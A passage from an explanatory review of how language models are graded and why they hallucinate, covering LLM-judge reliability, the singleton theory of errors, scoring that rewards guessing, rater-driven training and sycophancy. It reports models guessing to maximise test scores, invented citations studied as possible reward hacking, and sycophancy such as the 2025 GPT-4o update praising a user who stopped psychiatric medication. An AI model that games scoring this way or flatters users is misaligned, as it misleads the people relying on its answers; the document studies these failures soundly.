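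The researchers attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but that seems to explain only about half of it. Their raw figure leaves out all pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The researchers put chance agreement at about one third. If an agreement of 85% covered the same pairs as kappa, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The reported kappa for a grader at that level is about 0.48, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 65% with ties included. By this estimate, leaving out ties accounts for about 20 points of the gap and chance for about 17, and the graders did much worse on pairs that the experts called a tie.

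Human raters also disagree with each other too often for any grader to reach a kappa of 1 against them. Yagubyan cites 81% agreement between human evaluators on MT-Bench, so a grader with 85% agreement may agree with people about as often as they agree with each other.

Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 items where the standard is objective correctness and not preference. They ran most graders several times at temperature 0 to see whether the verdicts repeated, and swapped the order of the replies. The results for four of the graders show how little one good score says about the others:

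| Grader | Kappa, people's preferences (MT-Bench) | Kappa, correctness (JudgeBench) | Repeatability on MT-Bench (1 = perfect) | Verdicts that changed after a swap (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 37% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most repeatable verdicts on MT-Bench and also the strongest bias towards one position. The share of wins for the reply shown first differed from 50% by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 points for Gemini. A developer who only repeated the test with the replies in the same order would have concluded that these two graders were the most dependable.

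Length had almost no effect on the verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, whereas reports from 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to length. Those figures measure different things, and the new study used only one grading prompt, so they do not show exactly how much the bias has shrunk. The researchers also switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, and graders that reason before answering may behave differently.

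Norman and colleagues recommend that, before using a grader, developers report kappa alongside raw agreement, swap the order of the replies, and run the test at least three times. Developers should also use at least one test of preference and one of correctness. The work these checks take is small compared with the harm of choosing a product based on a biased comparison.

### Repeated verdicts

Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the grader's most common one. The rate was 2.9% on about half of the 29 tasks and 23.6% on the rest. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because the graders could also call a tie, so the most common verdict could have less than half the votes.

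These runs used a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The software also varied the order of the replies between runs, so some of the changes may be due to that order rather than random sampling.

The study is small, both graders are older OpenAI models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose replies of similar quality, which makes reversals more likely. When the graders scored the replies separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so either verdict is defensible. The harm comes from running the comparison once and announcing a winner, which fits the graders' apparent weakness with ties on MT-Bench.

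The graders also disagreed with each other. Their usual verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the usual verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

A majority vote over several runs reduces the effect of random variation. On average, 11 runs were enough to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. However, more votes will not correct a bias that affects every run.

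### Agreement with people or correctness

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, law professor Posner found a very high correlation between his exam grades and ChatGPT's, although he had given it little guidance. He then joined a team of five professors who had AI regrade exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. A high correlation shows that two graders rank students similarly, but not that they give the same grades. If a model gave every student ten marks fewer than the professor did, the correlation would still be perfect, but some students who should have passed would fail.

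Exam grading also has no standard entirely separate from the professors. Salinas et al. (2026) accept this for AI tutors in subjects without a single right answer and use agreement among experts as the standard, so their method depends on the experts' shared judgement being sound. Evaluators flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. The evaluators' preferences were consistent with one another, which the researchers take as a sign of shared professional standards. The researchers then used a grader model to extend the evaluation to more AI systems.

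Measuring a model by its agreement with people and by its accuracy can give opposite results. GPT-5 always chose the correct state's law and the judges did so 52% of the time, so its agreement with them was also 52%. If each state's law was correct in half the cases, kappa would be about 0.04, and a developer who used the judges as the standard would have rejected a model that made no errors. The opposite risk is accepting an inaccurate grader. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 graders at matching people's preferences but twentieth at recognising correct answers.

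Correctness is the better standard for a model's grades wherever someone can check the answer independently, and people's preferences are the right standard when the goal is to predict what readers will like. Many tasks need both standards. When a model grades an essay, for example, a developer can check the facts against sources and compare the model's style score with several teachers' scores, after measuring how far the teachers agree.

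Neither standard settles what a court should do when the law does not clearly favor one outcome. More data on what judges usually decide would not show what they ought to decide, and there may be no correct answer to check a decision against. Posner wants a person to make such decisions so that others can argue about them.

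## How training and scoring produce confident false statements

Chatbots get many questions wrong even when the right answer is documented somewhere. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know.

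In the *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace confident false statements to two causes. Pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements even if its training text contains none, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. The article develops an argument that OpenAI first released in 2025. The claim about pretraining has a mathematical proof, but the claim about tests also depends on how developers respond to test results, which is harder to establish.

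### From generating text to classifying it

The proof compares generating a statement with classifying a given statement as valid or not. Any language model can act as a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might generate. If that classifier makes mistakes, the model must also generate errors.

A statement of a woman's birthday could plausibly name any of 365 days. One of these statements is valid and the other 364 are errors. V is the set of valid statements, and E is the set of errors. The training text is assumed to contain only valid statements.

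The classifier then takes a test. Half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random with equal chances. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors (here the cut-off is 1/364), and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

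The generation error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which here is only 1/364. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the cut-off as the difference between how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output and in the training text.

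Suppose this birthday was not in the model's training data, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off, so the classifier rejects all 365 statements. It misclassifies only the valid items, which make up half the test. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

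The proof deals separately with statements above and below the cut-off. Any false statement above the cut-off has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test. Each such statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. If the model is calibrated, the share of low-probability statements in its output is within δ of their share in the training text. Very little of this low-probability output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false. Adding this case to the one above the cut-off gives the bound.

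Pretraining should make δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the cut-off as a group, scaling those probabilities down would fit the training text better, and pretraining keeps making such adjustments until they stop improving the fit. A small δ is a modest requirement because it concerns only one cut-off. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though it had learned nothing from the training text.

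The δ term also allows a language model to avoid hallucination. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. If the training text gives the woman's birthday 60% of the time and abstains the other 40%, this model abstains 60 percentage points too often, and its δ of 0.6 cancels the rest of the bound. The theorem does rule out a model that closely matches its training text, lacks some of the facts and still makes no errors.

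Adding more abstentions to the training text would not solve this. Those abstentions reflect what the writers didn't know, which may have little to do with what the model has failed to learn.

### Facts that appear only once

To turn the bound into a figure, someone has to know the misclassification rate. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate by counting how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. They call the result the singleton rate. (Other researchers call such facts "monofacts".)

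Suppose a training set has ten mentions of birthdays: four of Einstein's, four of Marie Curie's, and one each from the obituaries of two private people. The two people mentioned only once are singletons, so the singleton rate is two in ten, or 20%. If one mention is removed at random, there is also a 20% chance that its subject disappears from the set. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new mentions should concern people who don't appear in the training set. This method of using singletons to estimate how often new cases will appear goes back to Alan Turing.

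The model may well have memorized the two birthdays from the obituaries. Birthdays that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many other people's birthdays are missing from it, and for those people a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. This leads to the article's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

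The full theorem subtracts a few terms from that figure. With N training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For 100 million mentions of birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum is about 18%, less δ. For one million mentions it is only about 8%, so the rule of thumb works best for very large collections of text. The theorem also includes an upper limit: a calibrated method exists whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. With enough data, no calibrated method could do much better.

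At the other extreme, nearly all country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound forces no errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this because it sets only a minimum error rate.

### Errors from poor models

Models also make errors that don't involve rare facts. A model may miscount the letters in a word even though every letter is in the question, probably because it receives text as tokens. "Blueberry" might arrive as "blue" and "berry", with no separate letters to count. If a type of model can't represent the difference between right and wrong answers, it will misclassify them however much data it has, and by the classification bound it will also generate errors.

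Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose one sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and another begins "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. Newer models use far more of the text and don't have this problem.

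Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are harder to explain. Authors list their publications on websites and CVs, and other authors cite them, so few should be singletons. The article suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This explanation is consistent with the bound, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

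Post-training removes many of the errors left by pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some survive because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a guess earns an expected 1/365 of a point, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining on any question where the guess has some chance of being right, so the best strategy under this rule is never to abstain.

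The researchers examined ten influential leaderboard tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a grader model following the instructions might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 out of 10, because it doesn't help the user, and give 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some factual errors. Some tests properly reward abstention, but they rarely appear on the leaderboards that get the most attention.

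Kalai and colleagues also reran OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, and the older o4-mini again got somewhat more answers right and far more wrong. When they added an instruction that only correct answers would receive credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, or nearly ten additional wrong answers for each additional right one.

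This is good evidence that the usual scoring rewards guessing. It is weaker evidence that scoring is why hallucinations persist, because that explanation also requires developers to favour whatever raises the score. They surely do to some extent, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy than its predecessor under ordinary conditions.

### Penalties for wrong answers

One old remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

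p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero, which means p must be greater than L/(1 + L). The article calls this threshold t. A test-taker who is 60% sure should therefore answer under a light penalty and abstain under a heavy one:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if more confident than (t) | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
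| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and zero for a wrong answer. For example, if abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Researchers have used penalties for wrong answers for decades, but usually without including them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question. The right penalty depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an abbreviation does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A model given the penalty can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors would do more harm. Developers could add open rubrics to the tests they already use, so that the scores people look at would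 give credit for admitting uncertainty.

### The SimpleQA experiment

To see what open rubrics would change, the researchers tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The method assumes that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned but often change a guess. The researchers ran the test in February 2026 on four leading models, all since superseded.

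| Model | Right answers, before and after the check | Wrong answers, before and after | Score with a stated penalty of 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

(The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting one published score from another, so rounding may put them out by a point.)

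Measured by ordinary accuracy, the check made every model look worse. Gemini's score fell by 10 points, even though it gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers. With an open rubric, all four models scored higher with the check than without it, whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 9. A developer comparing those scores would have a reason to adopt the check.

The check also helped when the rubric set no penalty for wrong answers. The instructions then told the model never to abstain, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers, which raised Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73. The gain came from choosing between answers, since abstaining can't raise accuracy if a guess would have had any chance of being right.

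Much of the benefit comes from having a penalty at all. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without stating it to the models, the check still raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Both models could evidently withhold some of their worst guesses when the penalty was stated.

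The models did not abstain often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment shows only which method would score better under the new scoring, not whether that scoring would change how developers train their models.

### Tests of the singleton relation

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the pretraining theory on models simple enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. As the rate increased, the share of false statements rose steadily from about 0% to about 50%.

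Errors increased with singletons, as the theory predicts, but the rule of thumb implies 100% errors at the top end. The calibration term must explain the difference, and these models did become less calibrated as singletons increased. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not check the inequality strictly. Their results therefore support the claim that rare facts lead to more errors, but give little reason to infer an exact error rate from the singleton rate.

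The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained four small models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making models overconfident about some facts. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut the smallest T5 model's hallucinations by about 40%, with little change in its accuracy on direct questions. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory, reviewed this study for the journal, so an independent test would be useful.

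Poor calibration doesn't reduce errors by itself. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports more hallucination after training that limits how much a model can learn from any single record. The researchers reused the bigram experiment to study how the resulting miscalibration contributes to hallucination. In Miao and Kearns's experiment, the reduction in errors seems to have come from moving probability towards facts that the model had already learned well.

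The theory also assumes that the data offer no clue to a missing fact. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for birthplaces, since a Finnish surname makes Helsinki a better guess than Lima. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the assumptions of an earlier 2024 version of the theorem, a model could almost never state a truth missing from its training data. The paper replaces the assumption about missing facts with one that lets some unseen statements be much more plausible than others.

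They then trained two open models to propose chemical formulas, varying the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. In a test of one model on unseen materials from the same database, a higher singleton rate led to more wrong formulas and more correct new ones. If half of the plausible candidates are true, a model should produce about one discovery for each false statement. A high singleton rate is therefore bad for a reference tool but may be useful in a research tool if somebody checks the proposals.

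*Innovation* (2026), a mathematical study of the same 2024 theorem, shows that the size of the training data can matter too. Without the assumption that all unseen statements have equal expected probability, the theorem's guarantee of errors weakens as the data grow and eventually disappears. Errors could still occur in practice even when the proof no longer requires them.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching terms in medical notes to standard code numbers. It found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented its code. This seems to contradict the link with rarity, but the theory concerns how often the training text pairs a concept with its code, which the study did not measure. Even a common illness may have a code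 that hardly anyone writes out.

### Post-training and search

The singleton theorem is about pretrained models, but almost everyone uses post-trained models. The bound still holds for them, but post-training can make δ so large that the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should abstain much more often than its training text does. The singleton rate therefore can't be used to predict how often ChatGPT will be wrong about birthdays.

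Search weakens the link further. A model that finds the woman's birth certificate online doesn't need to have seen her birthday in training. But some facts are not online and some questions have no answer, and a test that counts only right answers would still reward guessing on those. So the argument about scoring applies to products with search even where the singleton result does not.

Post-training can also make fabrication more common. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested 12 versions of open models, from three families at four stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in the versions with pretraining only and 56.7% after post-training. When the prompt included a request for citations, the rate rose sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the others.

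A model that hasn't had post-training may not follow a request for sources, so these figures don't show that it has more knowledge of the literature. But they make it unlikely that poor storage of titles fully explains invented references. Naboulsi suspected that training rewards answers that look well sourced. In support, a simple program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

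Before collecting the data, Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most in the situations that most encouraged it, but this did not happen. The models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, and that settling it would require changing the reward during training. Rewards based on human ratings are an obvious candidate for such an experiment.

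### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Open rubrics can only work if models act on them. In the SimpleQA experiment, models abstained more as the threshold rose. But *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 leading models almost never abstained on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, even when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100. The researchers told the models the penalty, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The type of question may explain part of the difference, since a model can work towards an answer in mathematics but has to recall an obscure date.

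Other models abstain too readily. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the confidence threshold for answering was only 10%. It also cites evidence that telling a model to abstain can affect its behaviour more than the size of the penalty does. In other research it describes, models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps. This suggests that models often have some of the information they need but don't combine it properly.

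The wording of an instruction also affects how often a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models with an instruction to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. But when the instruction was paraphrased 20 ways at a threshold of 100%, 13 of the paraphrases produced abstention rates above 80%. A test that used only one wording could have made the same model look either reckless or careful.

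Even a model that followed every stated penalty would have to infer the stakes in ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it needs to be before it answers. Someone who asks about a lift's weight limit expects the chatbot to infer that a wrong answer could be dangerous. Open rubrics test whether a model can adjust to stated stakes, so measuring whether it can infer them would require a separate test.

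Scoring every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1982, but check the register", which many users would find most helpful. Kalai and colleagues would like future tests to account for such answers.

### Errors about facts the model knows

The singleton result explains errors about facts that a model never learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where models know the relevant facts but still get the question wrong. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because text about short distances usually does, and overlook that the car has to be there.

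For their main test, they wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. The models had no access to search and had to choose between the two names. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. (Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its low rate may be misleading.)

The researchers also asked about the deciding facts in two separate, simpler questions. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly in 76% of cases, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Those mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. No model answered both simpler questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

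Some models made far fewer errors when given more time to reason. Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, while GPT-5.2 improved only slightly and Gemini did slightly worse.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often associations appear in the training text. A model might name Einstein, for example, because he is strongly linked to relativity, even when the description says that the person did not formulate the theory. They could not examine the companies' training data, so this remains a hypothesis. A simpler version, that models prefer the more famous name, turned out to be wrong, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two.

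These findings are consistent with the classification bound, which covers errors of any origin, but they limit what we can conclude from the singleton rate, because a model may have seen a fact many times and still fail to use it. The questions were also designed to be misleading and offered only two names, so we can infer little from the error rates about how often this happens in everyday use, or about cases like PGGB, where a model invents an answer.

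## Why people accept fluent errors, and what training on their approval does

An invented answer does harm mostly when somebody believes it and acts on it. The consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) describes a review of research on AI advisers that separates three things earlier studies often confused. Scepticism is recognising that a reply is wrong or may need checking, verification is checking it against other sources, and reliance is using it in a decision. A traveller may doubt a chatbot's claim that she needs no visa and still book the flight without looking it up.

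### What readers already know

Suppose people who have passed a quiz on The Lord of the Rings read chatbot conversations about it, some fluent and some clumsy, with false statements in both kinds. If the readers miss these errors, the fluent writing may have misled them, or they may not know those facts. Comparing how often they miss errors in each kind would help to separate these explanations, because gaps in knowledge should affect both equally.

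Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people who had little relevant knowledge, according to a Hungarian news report, PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who got wrong advice from an AI gave the right answer a third as often, yet were more than twice as confident.

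Taking advice is reasonable for someone who can't remember the colour of a shirt, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that these people were gullible. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have no reason to look the answer up, as they might if they knew they were guessing.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the ways people decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new problem. Good writing, for example, is now a much weaker clue that a source is reliable. A clear, well-organised letter about tax law used to be a sign that its writer had some training, because few people without training could write one. A chatbot writes equally well whether or not it has the rules right.

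### What readers infer from the wording

A reader who can't judge the facts can still look for signs of doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works with 301 people in the United States and three models that have since been superseded. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups got multiple-choice questions of up to professional difficulty, which most participants lacked the expertise to answer alone. The other groups got trivia questions and were told not to look anything up.

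The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which chatbots don't normally display. For the multiple-choice questions, that confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

When a right answer and a wrong answer are paired at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one in about 75% to 78% of pairs. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one in only 59% to 60%, where chance would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey. People who review a chatbot's work for a living have the same difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones unless they can check the facts.

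Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but this may be partly due to how the researchers chose them. They included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the two models got only 50% and 55% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

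In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations so that some began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but did not help them spot errors. On the measure where random guessing scores 50%, readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

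The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a chatbot that expresses doubt when its confidence is low. Readers' estimates were more accurate in this subset and better separated right answers from wrong ones. So people do use warnings sensibly, but the chatbot has to give them when its confidence is low.

### Who checks

A friendly manner can make false claims more convincing, even absurd ones. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more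 credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

Participants also got one of four designs: a small warning icon, a button they had to click to check the reply, an optional button to check it, or no way of checking. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button used it.

Some of the people who chose to click the button were probably more suspicious to begin with, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust. In everyday use, probably fewer than half of people check, because there is no button next to the reply and checking takes more than one click.

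Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that checking a chatbot's answers depended on the person, with some people always checking and others never doing so, although both groups had fact-checking tools. A warmer chatbot led people to agree more with its wrong answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do better for other reasons. Two chatbots can also repeat the same mistake if they learned it from similar text.

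### How ratings become a training signal

Long explanations, a confident tone and a friendly manner make readers trust a reply more, whether or not it is true. This matters all the more because developers also use people's judgements to train the chatbot.

The process begins with comparisons. A developer has a model write two replies to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every reply a score that predicts them. A common formula is

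probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training program changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. People never read most of these replies. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because training on the score alone could lead the chatbot to write strange text that happens to score well.

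Nothing in this loop checks a reply against the facts unless a rater did so at the start. Suppose one reply gives a wrong date confidently, another gives the right date with some hesitation, and raters who can't check the date choose the confident one 60% of the time. A chatbot that copied the raters' preferences would give the wrong date 60% of the time. But this training favours the higher-scoring reply, so it can turn a slight preference into a nearly constant habit. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply, and the penalty for departing from that starting point is fairly weak (0.1 in the usual formula), it gets the best overall score by giving the wrong date 98% of the time.

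The result changes quickly if some of the raters check. The table assumes that those who do always choose the right date, while the others still choose the wrong one 60% of the time:

| Raters who check the date | Share of raters who choose the wrong date | Wrong dates after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 54% | 83% |
| 20% | 48% | 31% |
| 50% | 30% | Under 0.1% |

These figures are invented, and a real reward model learns general features of replies that people like rather than a separate score for every question. If it learns to favour confident wording from questions nobody checked, that may affect its scores for other questions. So may a preference for correct arithmetic learned from raters who can do the sum.

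The example shows why training on ratings can improve a chatbot's accuracy and also teach it bad habits. Raters can see when a recipe leaves out the eggs or a short calculation is wrong, so their choices reward getting these right. They are less likely to notice a wrong page number in a court judgment. Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance also push chatbots to sound sure.

### Do people reward the truth?

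*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people may rate a chatbot more highly when it misleads them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and in the main version allowed it to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than people whose model argued against it, and they reported more trust in AI.

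If a developer had used those ratings as rewards, the misleading model would have received the higher reward. But the participants were ordinary users in a conversation, whereas a company can train its raters and give them time to look things up.

Truth also had several advantages in the same study. Arguing against a conspiracy produced more large changes of belief than promoting one did, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the accurate conversations improved the posts considerably, while the misleading ones had little effect. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. So a model's persuasiveness doesn't depend on whether its claims are true, but its developer can strongly influence how accurate those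 claims are.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Unlike hallucination, it depends on cues from the user. A chatbot that invents a birthday for a stranger is hallucinating, while one that accepts a wrong birthday because the user insists on it is being sycophantic. The two can occur together, for example when a chatbot makes up a source to support the user's opinion.

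Anthropic researchers were the first to document the problem systematically. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that training on human ratings made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that this tendency was stronger in larger models. A year later, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants of the time. The assistants rated a text more highly if the user claimed to have written it, abandoned correct answers when the user asked "are you sure?", leaned towards answers the user had hinted at, and repeated the user's mistakes.

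Sharma and colleagues also examined the ratings Anthropic had used for training. Both the raters and the reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a truthful one. This finding is more direct evidence for the feedback loop than the finished chatbots' behaviour, because it shows the preference in the data developers train on.

Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Internet text contains many examples of people agreeing with each other, and Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models were more sycophantic on questions of opinion when they were larger or had more training in following instructions. They reduced this sycophancy with a small set of artificial training examples in which the model disagreed with users' false statements.

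### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, a ChatGPT update gave the public a clear demonstration of what training on users' approval can do. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users reported that the chatbot was lavishly praising trivial messages and endorsing dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and completed the withdrawal for free users two days later.

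OpenAI traced the change to a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had kept sycophancy under control. OpenAI also admitted that it had not tested properly for sycophancy before the release and had set aside concerns from its own testers.

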